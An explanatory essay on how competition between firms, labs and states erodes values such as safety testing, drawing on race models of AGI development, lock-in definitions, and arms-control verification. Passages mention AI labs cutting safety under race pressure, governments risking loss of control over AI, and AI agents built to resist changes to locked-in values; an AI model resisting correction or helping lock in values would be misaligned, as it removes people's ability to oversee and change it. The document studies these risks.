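# Path dependence and lock-in of values in competitive technology races

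## What it means for a value to be sacrificed, restored or locked in

Two firms are developing the same kind of machine, and each runs a month-long safety test on every new model. One firm drops the test to sell a month sooner, and the other drops it too to avoid falling behind. They reach the market together, just as they would have if both had kept testing, and from then on neither tests. Managers at both firms may still think the test is worth having, but a firm that resumed it alone would give its rival a month's lead.

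Research on path dependence and lock-in in technology races concerns whether something rivals gave up to keep pace with one another comes back after they have ended level, and what determines whether it does. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2014) writes that the rivals probably end up as evenly matched as before, "but the sacrificed value is gone forever" (excerpted in *Notes From Moloch*). A reply, *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, finds him too pessimistic and attributes much of the pessimism to an apparent assumption that everyone is wholly selfish. It argues that niceness can win if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. Whether the loss is permanent depends on what was sacrificed and why.

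### Race, value, sacrifice, restoration

A technology race is a contest in which states, firms or other groups gain by developing or adopting a technology sooner, or more fully, than their rivals. The gain can be as small as an extra month of sales, and there need not be a single prize.

A value is anything people care about for more than its use in winning, such as safety, privacy, equality, restraint in war or open science. Testing a machine serves a value for an engineer who doesn't want it to hurt anyone, but it is a sales tactic for a firm that tests only because customers pay extra for tested machines. If customers stop paying extra, that firm can drop the tests without losing anything it cares about. In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith adds leisure, beauty and concern for the weak to the list of things that hard competition might erode. He starts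 from the observation that power wins competitions and that power and goodness are different concepts, even if they sometimes coincide.

A value is sacrificed when someone gives up some of it in exchange for competitive performance. A firm that replaces a test with a better one has not made a sacrifice. In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe uses "value erosion" to describe competition that keeps pushing decision-makers to make such sacrifices until worse values spread and become entrenched.

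A sacrificed value is restored when people act on it again in practice. A firm that publishes a new testing policy but keeps shipping untested machines has not restored anything. Restoration can also be partial, as when a firm that dropped a four-week test brings back a two-week version.

Who wants the value back also varies, and Carlsmith criticizes Alexander's essay for blurring two situations that differ on this point. In the first, which he calls negative-sum dynamics, competition leaves every participant worse off than some available alternative would. The two firms are in this position if both care about safety. So are two countries that build huge arsenals against each other when both would rather have spent the money elsewhere. The remedy is coordination, which is hard to achieve, though no participant wants it to fail.

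The situation is harder when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. This is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's idea that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use, and so have no built-in disadvantage. It fails when copying a rival means giving up what they care about. Suppose one firm's owners are indifferent to injuries. They give up nothing by skipping the test, and a careful rival can match them only by becoming careless. The indifferent owners also have no reason to sign a deal that brings testing back.

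### Three senses of convergence

Rivals that "converge" may have reached parity (equal capability), sameness (all have made the same sacrifice) or agreement (all have settled on common terms). The two firms have parity and sameness but no agreement.

Two firms can have parity in a race without acting the same way, for example if only one keeps testing and it makes up the lost month by working faster elsewhere. Both could also stop testing while one stayed a year ahead, and a leader and a straggler could sign the same rule.

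Whether the test can be restored depends on which of these has happened. Parity can leave less room for restoration than a comfortable lead does, because a firm that is a year ahead can spend a month on testing and still come first, while a firm that is exactly level cannot. If sameness means that both firms have stopped testing, neither gains an advantage over the other by skipping the test, so both could resume it together without either losing its place. But neither still runs the test, so neither can relearn it from the other. Agreement can remove the penalty for testing, provided that the terms include the test and each firm can see whether the other complies. The firms might equally well agree on a common standard that omits the test, which would help to lock in the loss.

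Alexander's rivals end up "once again equally competitive" because they have all sacrificed the same value. He says this result is unavoidable from inside the system "given insufficient coordination", which leaves open the possibility that rivals could avoid it by agreement.

### Path dependence and lock-in

The economic historian Douglas Puffert writes that in a path-dependent process, choices people make under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions have changed. His example is the standard railway gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. The British engineer George Stephenson had used that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and carried it over to the first modern railways. Trains running at 300 kilometres an hour still use it. In a race, the temporary condition is the rivalry, and the worry is that the rivals' habits will outlast it.

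*Path Dependence* (Scott Page, 2006) gives a stricter definition, under which a process is path-dependent only if the order of past events can matter, and not just which events occurred. Page uses an urn holding one maroon and one brown ball to show how easily the two are confused. Someone draws a ball, returns it, and adds another of the same colour. Drawing three maroons and then a brown has a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1 in 20. Drawing the brown first and then three maroons has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1 in 20, and both sequences leave the urn with the same contents. Later draws therefore depend on which colours have been drawn, but not on their order. For the two firms, order probably does matter. A bad accident may bring the test back if the test laboratory is still standing, but may not if it happens a year after the firms have sold the laboratory.

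Page also distinguishes processes in which the past affects what happens next from those in which it affects the long-run outcome. This distinction matters when judging whether a value is lost forever. Suppose, for illustration, that the firms have a 10 per cent chance of stopping in any year when they are testing, and a 2 per cent chance of restarting in any year when they are not. Periods of testing then last ten years on average and gaps last fifty. Over a very long period, the firms test in one year out of six (0.02 divided by 0.12), whatever they were doing at the start. An engineer who starts work during a gap might never see a test in her career, even though the loss is not permanent.

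This is an instance of the ergodic theorem. If a process has a finite number of states, the rules for moving between them stay fixed, and every state can eventually lead to every other, the long-run pattern does not depend on history. So anyone who claims that a value is gone forever has to say which of those conditions fails. Page warns that it is harder than it sounds to show that no route leads back. Even if a route back exists, the rules may change. Suppose the chance that the firms restart testing is 2 per cent in the first year and then halves every year, as testers retire and their skills fade. The chance that the firms ever test again is then only about 4 per cent.

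Lock-in is the stronger notion, and writers disagree about how strong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) uses the word for choices that have become difficult to reverse. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves it for past choices that make the alternatives effectively inaccessible. The difference matters because a value that is merely difficult to restore may well return.

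*AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, Forethought, 2023) defines lock-in by a drop in uncertainty rather than by difficulty. A feature of the world is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and much less uncertainty afterwards, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability. The paper applies the same test to values. Global value lock-in happens when powerful actors could previously have ended up with many different values, and afterwards all hold values from a much narrower set and are very unlikely to leave it.

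They chose this over the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, in which lock-in makes key aspects of the future "almost impossible to change", because Ord's requires deciding who counts as able to change what. That is hard to decide if, say, someone has built the agents in charge to dislike certain changes.

The definition helps date a loss. In the invented example, lock-in happens when the chance of restarting the test collapses, which may be many years after the firms drop it. Dropping the test locks nothing in, because the long-run forecast is the same the day after as the day before. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their definition does not distinguish a rash decision to freeze someone's current best guess from the settled view of a society that has thought hard and remains open to changing its mind.

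The philosopher William MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but prefers another term. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he objects that "lock-in" suggests a state nobody can escape, whereas some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change course at any time but never do. Similarly, the managers of the two firms could reinstate the test, but if it is certain that they never will, the machines are no safer than if reinstating it were impossible.

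His alternative, "persistent path-dependence", covers effects that might easily not have occurred, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. He adds that there is no sharp boundary between lock-in and lesser forms of path dependence, since nobody has defined how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall is "significant".

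Both works consider enormous spans of time because they argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the intellectual work that humans can, might hold values in place for millions of years. A claim that a safety test or a limit on weapons is locked in needs its own time horizon, because being locked in for thirty years is different from being locked in forever.

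### Four ways to lose a value

Two industries in which nobody tests can look identical from outside but have very different prospects for restoring testing. It helps to sort losses by what is missing, roughly from the easiest to undo to the hardest. These categories are a convenience, not an established taxonomy, and a real loss will often fit more than one.

In the mildest case, a practice stops even though people still want it. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), gives the example of professional ice hockey players, who went without helmets even after one of them, Teddy Green, had suffered a terrible head injury. One player told *Newsweek* that going without a helmet was foolish, but that he did it "because the other guys don't" wear one. He said nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear a helmet. Another player, Don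 Awrey, announced that he would start wearing one whatever anybody said, but Schelling notes that he didn't.

The central number in Schelling's analysis is k, the size of the smallest group whose members gain by showing restraint together while everyone else carries on as before. For the two firms k is two, so neither gains by testing alone.

A column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that hockey players almost always favoured a helmet rule when they voted in secret ballots, which is direct evidence that they wanted helmets even when they did not wear them. Sarah Wise and Steve Scott, who model the spread of helmets through peer influence and a league mandate, describe a rise from virtually no use in the mid-1960s to almost universal use. Hockey shows that people can want a practice they do not follow, and that a rule can help to introduce it. It is weaker evidence about restoring something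 lost, because helmets had never been common before.

A lost value is harder to restore when the institutions or equipment that supported it have disappeared. After firms stop running a test, they may sell the laboratory, the testers may find other work, and the body that certified the results may close. Even if firms want the test back, someone then has to pay to rebuild what it needs. Economists call the cost of moving from an established arrangement to another a switching cost.

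The loss is deeper when people no longer want what they lost. This can happen through value drift, which is unplanned change in what a person or society values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that agriculture, by bringing larger groups to live close together, favoured hierarchical political organisation and so probably shifted people from egalitarian values towards an acceptance of hierarchy. A rule that everyone would welcome can help the hockey players, but not engineers who have never seen the test run and regard it as a superstition of their elders, since none of them would propose the rule.

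Finally, the people who wanted the value may be dead or powerless. MacAskill cites the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 of them over twenty years. By 1350 Catharism had vanished from Europe. No technology race was involved, but the case shows how completely a value can be lost when its holders and their way of life are destroyed. The ranking is less certain when the holders are alive but powerless, because a defeated minority that still wants the old practice may offer a better chance of restoring it than a contented majority that has forgotten it.

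### Losses that ought to last

A value, as defined here, need not be a good one. Mary I of England had Protestants burned at the stake and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity outlawed the Mass and penalised people who stayed away from Anglican services. If both queens prized religious uniformity for its own sake, it was a value in this sense, and few people today would want it restored. Permanence isn't always bad either. Finnveden and colleagues count the lock-in of bad values as a possible existential catastrophe, but they think it might be good to secure some basic human rights for a very long time. They also see a case for institutions that can be changed only by a few approved means, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Whether rivals can recover a value and whether they should are separate questions. Even the month-long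 safety test would need a new justification if the machines had changed so much that it no longer caught anything.

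## How competition leads rivals to give up a value

Competition can remove a value by making people afraid to keep it. It can also do so without changing anyone's mind, if the firms that keep the value shrink while others grow.

### Choice and selection

Fear can lead each of the two firms to drop its safety test even if it hasn't seen the other do so. A manager who suspects that her rival will skip the test may accept a greater risk of injuries rather than come second, and the rival's managers may think the same about her. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this reasoning to governments, whose officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

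Selection can remove a value from a market even if no firm abandons it out of fear. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that two firms start out the same size and one has never cared about testing. It reinvests what the careful firm spends on tests, so it grows by 10 per cent a year while the careful firm grows by 7. After 25 years the careless firm is twice as large. After a century the careful firm has about 6 per cent of their combined business, assuming nobody has bought it. It still tests every machine it makes, but almost no machine on the market has been tested. Selection can work much faster in a race with a finish line, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that developers willing to abandon safety may be the first to build AI far more capable than people.

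How a value was lost affects how it can be restored. An agreement to resume testing would suit two firms that each stopped for fear of falling behind, but not a firm that never cared about testing and outlasted its careful rivals. These two routes probably reinforce each other, since seeing a careful competitor go out of business can make other firms afraid to keep testing.

### From technology in general to any value

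In 2015, five years before he wrote about value erosion, Dafoe proposed an account of technological change based on competition, which he called military-economic adaptationism. Scholars had long disagreed about whether technology shapes society or people shape technology, and most used "technological determinism" as a label for views they wanted to dismiss. Dafoe argued that either side can be right depending on conditions, most importantly the scale of analysis. Someone who studies one firm over ten years sees engineers, customers and officials making real choices, but across many countries and several centuries, military and economic competition holds those choices to a narrow path because societies that stray from it lose wars or markets.

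The theory doesn't predict what a particular firm will do about its safety test. It also applies only where competition is strong enough to harm those who fall behind, so a country with weak neighbours or a firm with a protected market can keep a value for a long time even if it is a competitive disadvantage.

Dafoe's argument about value erosion starts from the familiar worry that developers in a high-stakes race will cut corners on safety. He points out that the same reasoning applies to any value if keeping it reduces performance. His examples from global economic competition include privacy, relative equality and markets free of monopoly. In a handbook chapter written in 2022, he illustrates the last of these with talking points that Mark Zuckerberg took to the US Congress. If anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, Zuckerberg planned to answer that doing so would strengthen Chinese companies.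 The talking points are evidence that executives find this argument useful, but not that foreign competition kept Facebook from being broken up.

Dafoe's account combines the two routes. Rivals first choose to give up a value, and selection then spreads the result among countries, companies or machines. He credits an earlier version to Nick Bostrom's 2004 essay on human evolution. Dafoe is unsure whether it helps that the process is slow. People have more time to notice value erosion and organise against it than they would with a sudden catastrophe, but they may never become alarmed enough to act.

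One example in Alexander's essay on Moloch shows how competition can leave every rival worse off. A thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month, less $1 for every farm that lets its waste into the water. A filter costs $300 a month to run, so when everyone filters, every farm earns $700. If one farmer switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others notice and switch theirs off too. Once all thousand have done so, no farm has an advantage and they all earn nothing.

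The farmers end up on equal terms because they all give up the value. Under selection, those who kept it would go bankrupt, and only the survivors would then be on equal terms.

### A race with numbers

Alexander's story does not show how much of a value rivals will give up, or whether they might stop partway. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman answer this with a simple model of a race to build a powerful AI system. They say the model also fits other technologies with a large prize for finishing first.

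Several teams compete, each with a random capability between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

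A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In an example with e and µ both equal to 1, two teams start at a safety level of 0.9, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises from 50 to about 51 per cent. Winning is worth 0.9 to it and losing is worth nothing, so the extra chance of winning adds about 0.009 to its expected payoff. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by one percentage point in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. The team therefore gains about 0.004 by cutting. The other team has the same incentive, so it cuts too.

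The teams stop cutting safety at 0.5, where the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were perfectly safe, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. This matches Alexander's result, except that the rivals keep half of the value.

For any number of teams n, the resting point in this case is a safety level of µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

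| Race | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Same, but µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Same, but five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Risk falls as µ rises, because skill then matters more to winning and skipping precautions helps less. Risk also falls when there is less enmity between the teams. When µ is close to zero, taking risks is practically the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

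Adding teams usually raises the risk, because each team has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by taking risks. Adding teams can lower the risk when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. With e at 0.5 and µ at 6, the risk is about 2 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

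When every team's capability is public, the leading team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and enmity is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it by dropping just below 0.3, and would prefer a roughly 30 per cent chance of its own success to the leader's success. The leader therefore has to drop to 0.2, where the second team could overtake it only by giving up all safety, and would gain nothing. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so the danger is greatest when the teams are nearly level.

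I would not read much into the percentages, because nobody has measured µ or e for a real race. But the model does show that rivalry alone doesn't determine whether competitors give up a value, since two of the table's entries are zero.

The model also has a single finish line, which many races lack. Dafoe observes that once a country can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack, its 300th warhead adds little, so the country has less reason to sacrifice other things to build more. He thinks each further advance in AI, by contrast, may remain valuable.

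### What the 2026 models add

In the 2013 model, more safety directly worsens a competitor's position in the race. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some executives warn about AI while spending billions on it, and it gives them a selfish reason to want rules that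 bind everyone.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on which side of the same cutoff the industry is on. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms, by leaving them too little for safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project can each help under some conditions.

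According to UChicago Harris, a firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. But the economist Li Gan finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that this depends on the size of the prize. With three labs, a small act of restraint by one slows the others only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each lab would keep without it. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

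In Gan's main scenario, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. They take 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule sets one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, the labs take 69 months and the chance drops to 6 per cent. Without the rule, the chance is 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four.

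Gan then separates the reasons for hurrying by calculating how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. A lab requires a reduction of 0.25 per cent under the common rule, but 8.3 per cent when it is racing. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of the racing figure, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

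These are scenario figures, not estimates, and the last one is close to an assumption. Gan took the 75 per cent from another group's worked example and set the strength of the contest so that labs would put half of their computing power into research. Gan's test of a stricter safety requirement seems more useful for judging safety rules. When every lab in the model must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, the labs race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Restoring one safety practice may therefore achieve less than it seems to if the pressure that removed it remains.

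Two more models are about when rivals might stop. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote both men and model two firms in roughly their position. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, but using what they have already built is safe.

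If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. They go at least as far as a monopolist would, and no further than a firm that always wrongly believed its rival was about to quit. In one of the paper's examples, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize. With the sample values given, the race ends somewhere between about 1.9 and 3.5 units of time, compared with about 1.0 if the prize were split evenly whatever the firms did.

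That limit can disappear when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A firm that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, so both may race until the disaster comes. Distrust has a similar effect, because neither firm stops if each thinks it likely enough that the other is a fanatic who will never stop.

This can be reconciled with the 2013 finding that information raises the danger, because the two results concern different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider knowledge of how capable a rival is, which helps a team judge when a risk might be worth taking, while Fudenberg and Koh consider knowledge of whether a rival has stopped, which lets one firm's restraint lead to the other's. Even this second kind can do harm when trust is moderate, because with faster news a firm also loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

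Researchers also disagree about whether a greater danger makes rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it doesn't, because a catastrophe that would hit every player cancels out of their decisions about how soon to deploy. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach the opposite result for firms that can slow down, pause and restart while safety research catches up. They find that racing is the only stable pattern when the danger is low, and that racing and restraint are both stable when it is moderate. When the danger is high, firms no longer race at full speed at every stage.

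I find the second result more convincing when rivals can watch each other, because one firm's pause can then change what its rival does. If they can't, pausing may achieve nothing, however great the danger, and the pessimistic result seems more accurate.

### When buyers pay for the value

Competition does not push a firm to give up a value that helps it win. Customers often prefer safe products, and an unsafe one can ruin its maker. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that, for many types of AI accident, fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in safety, and that this investment is often hard to distinguish from improving the product.

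With one change, the 2013 model can include customers who reward safety. Suppose the reward offsets half of the competitive disadvantage that safety creates, so that a team's score is its capability minus half its safety level. In the two-team case with no information, both teams then choose full safety, and the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero. The reward only has to offset enough of the disadvantage that teams no longer gain by cutting safety.

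The objection rules out any general claim that competition destroys values, but it holds only when buyers can recognise the danger and would suffer from it themselves. A driver will pay for better brakes but has less reason to pay for a softer bonnet that protects pedestrians. Similarly, a cheap doorbell camera invades a neighbour's privacy rather than the buyer's. The insurance paper makes a similar exception for catastrophic AI risks. It argues that firms neglect these risks, and cites reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities. It adds that the race for market dominance can crowd out safety spending that would serve a firm's own long-term interests.

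The formal models can't show how much customers do to solve the problem, because Armstrong and colleagues include no customers in their model and Gan leaves revenue from customers out of what the labs try to maximise.

### Two centuries of improvement

The other objection is that people in much of the world have become richer, healthier and freer since the industrial revolution, even though countries and firms have competed hard throughout. If competition erodes values, it is surprising that so many values have done well.

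Dafoe replies that the period may be a special case. Earlier technological revolutions, such as the shift to agriculture, did not obviously improve people's lives. Industrial machines needed workers, so they made human labour more productive, and later economies benefited especially from educated, free workers. A government that wanted wealth and power therefore needed an educated population that supported it. AI could end this arrangement if it replaces more labour than it assists and governments come to need less from their citizens.

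The point about paying customers also applies to whole countries. If Dafoe is right, competition favoured schooling and liberty over the last two centuries because they helped countries win, and that history is no assurance that they will last once they stop helping.

Dafoe's reply is hard to test on the period it was made to explain. The value of labour and the freedom of labourers rose together, so a historian who credits reformers and constitutions can cite much the same record. Cases where the two did not rise together are more informative. Governments funded by oil or minerals need relatively little from their citizens' work. If such countries, under as much military and economic pressure as their neighbours, had generally treated their people just as well, that would be strong evidence against Dafoe's reply. Evidence that rights usually spread before educated labour became valuable,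 in places where forced labour was still more profitable, would be too.

AI may eventually provide a more direct test of Dafoe's claim. He would be wrong if machines took over most work, governments no longer needed their citizens' support, and strongly competing countries still preserved their people's freedoms and living standards for generations. A few years without decline wouldn't disprove the claim, because he expects the erosion to be gradual.

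## Why a value does not return by itself when rivals converge

Once both firms have dropped their safety test, skipping it no longer puts either firm ahead, but a firm that brought the test back alone would fall behind. The test therefore does not return by itself, even if managers at both firms still want it.

### Why rivals who have become alike stay alike

In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that competition makes competitors alike. No government stands above states to protect them, so a state that ignores a rival's successful methods risks defeat. His example was the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in advance. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, the major continental powers and Japan soon copied it. Britain and the United States didn't, which Waltz attributed to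 their position outside the immediate arena of competition.

Firms and states can copy a rival's decision to give up a value as easily as they can copy an invention. If one firm wins customers by skipping its safety test, its competitors learn to skip theirs, and the risk of losing customers then discourages them from bringing the tests back. A continental power that disbanded its general staff in 1880 would have been at a disadvantage against neighbours that still had one, even though all of them had once managed without. Waltz was describing a tendency, though, and his British and American exceptions suggest that a rival partly protected from competition can stay different.

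A simple game, with numbers invented for illustration, makes the problem exact. Suppose that running the test is worth 2 to each firm, because both care about injuries. A firm that skips the test while its rival keeps it gains an advantage worth 3, and its rival loses 3. One firm's payoffs are then:

| | Rival tests | Rival doesn't test |
|---|---|---|
| Firm tests | 2 | −1 |
| Firm doesn't test | 3 | 0 |

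A firm gains 1 by not testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore stop, and end up with 0 each when they could have had 2 each. If one firm then resumes testing alone, it drops from 0 to −1 while its rival rises from 0 to 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Like the hockey players, both firms would vote for a rule that brought the test back, unless one firm's owners had never cared about injuries.

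### How quickly cheating comes to light

The prospects improve if the firms expect to compete for years, because each can make its own testing depend on the other's. Suppose they agree to resume together, and each warns that it will stop for good if it catches the other cheating. Let d be the weight that a firm gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, and let k be the number of years before a firm discovers that its rival has cheated. (This k has nothing to do with the group size in Schelling's analysis.)

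An honest firm gets 2 every year, which is worth 2/(1 − d) in total. A firm that cheats gets 3 a year for k years and nothing afterwards, which is worth 3(1 − d^k)/(1 − d). Honesty is worth at least as much if d^k is at least 1/3. This requires d to be at least 0.33 if cheating is discovered after one year, 0.69 if after three, and 0.80 if after five.

Even a patient firm may fail this test. With a d of 0.95, the agreement could survive a delay of 21 years. But a 20 per cent chance each year that the race will end makes future payoffs count for less and lowers d to 0.76. A five-year delay is then too long. This is one reason it is hard to restore a value in a race that can end.

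Fast detection also lets the firms be more forgiving. With a d of 0.9 and discovery after one year, they need to suspend testing for only a year after each violation. The cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 a year later, which is worth 1.8 today. If discovery takes five years, the suspension has to last five years. Forgiveness matters because inspectors make mistakes. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement that ended for good at the first alarm would last only 20 years on average, even if nobody cheated.

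Dafoe describes how such misjudgements could reinforce themselves. When risky behaviour is hard to observe, people may come to think that their own organisation is careful and its rivals are reckless. Each side then takes more risks in response to recklessness it has partly imagined.

Even perfect detection would not start the agreement, because neither firm has a reason to resume testing if each expects the other never to test again, however patient they both are. Repeated competition makes it possible for the firms to restore testing together, but the loss stays just as stable until something changes what they expect of each other.

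### Why rivals refuse inspection

The firms could try to solve the problem of detection by letting each other's inspectors in, but states often refuse to do this, for reasons Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Countries spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, about 2.2 per cent of world output, and rivals could in principle negotiate the same balance of power at lower cost. The usual explanation for their failure is that each fears the other will cheat in secret, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can always make its arming visible by giving its rival enough access.

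The model has two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. A deal has to meet a transparency requirement: the monitoring state must be likely enough to detect cheating that the other state doesn't expect to gain from it. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a secret weapons programme costs 1 a year and has a 20 per cent chance of success within the year. Success would leave the state 20 better off than getting caught. The programme's expected gain is 20 per cent of 20, or 4, minus the cost of 1, which leaves 3.

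If the deal gives the state benefits worth 5, it will comply only if arming brings at least a 60 per cent chance of losing them. In the model, a successful programme always becomes known, which accounts for 20 of those percentage points. To make up the other 40, the monitoring state must catch half of the programmes that haven't yet succeeded.

The deal must also be safe for the state being inspected. Inspectors who visit a military base to look for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. If they would learn too much, the monitoring state may do better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the other state won't let them in. No deal is possible when deterring cheating requires more access than is safe to grant. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

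Without the trade-off, the two states in their model could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, even with imperfect monitoring. That result depends partly on the assumption that inspectors sometimes miss violations but never report one that didn't happen.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example of inspections that failed in this way. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq expected the United States to use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American officials had reason to be suspicious too, since Iraq planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. The inspections never gave enough assurance, which contributed to the invasion in 2003.

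Coe and Vaynman also find the trade-off in rivalries between the world wars and during the Cold War. The arms races in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but this figure doesn't show how much of that spending the trade-off caused. The trade-off isn't always severe. Analysts writing in War on the Rocks point out that arms control has been possible in tense periods as well as calmer ones.

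How much an inspection exposes a country's secrets depends on what the inspectors need to see. Factories that make nuclear material are large, slow and few in number, so inspectors can check them without touring the rest of the country. Turning that material into a bomb takes less space and time and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would need access to many military bases. Inspectors also learn fewer new secrets in a country that has a free press and where civilians own the relevant sites.

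The two firms face a commercial version of the problem, because someone who checks a rival's test records may also see its designs. Dafoe suggests leaving verification to an impartial body, as countries do with the International Atomic Energy Agency. This should help if both sides trust the body to keep secrets. Iraq's government feared what the United States would do with the inspectors' findings, even though the inspectors worked for the United Nations.

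AI looks difficult on most of these counts. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Dafoe considers computer hardware one of the more tangible things to inspect, but the same hardware runs civilian and military systems. Another obstacle, described by Vaynman and Volpe (2023) in *Dual Use Deception*, is that states don't want to lose valuable civilian uses by limiting weapons.

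### Level rivals and rivals who fall behind

Rivals can also converge by reaching equal capability. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the danger is greatest when teams are equally capable and know each other's capabilities.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) appear to find something different in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more within the round. From the fifth round onwards, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

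A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was a maximum risk, which the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. Applying these rules to a nine-round race, the expected length, gives the following expected payoffs, shown beside the share of Unsafe choices that players actually made from the second round on:

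| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Observed Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 56% |

Both players did badly if neither ever played Safe, but a single Unsafe move could win the whole prize at little risk, even in the most dangerous version. This may explain why people chose Unsafe more than half the time when the maximum risk was 90 per cent.

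The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. They had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference, and neither did a player's willingness to take risks, as measured in a separate gambling task. The findings about rivals and race position come from later, exploratory analysis.

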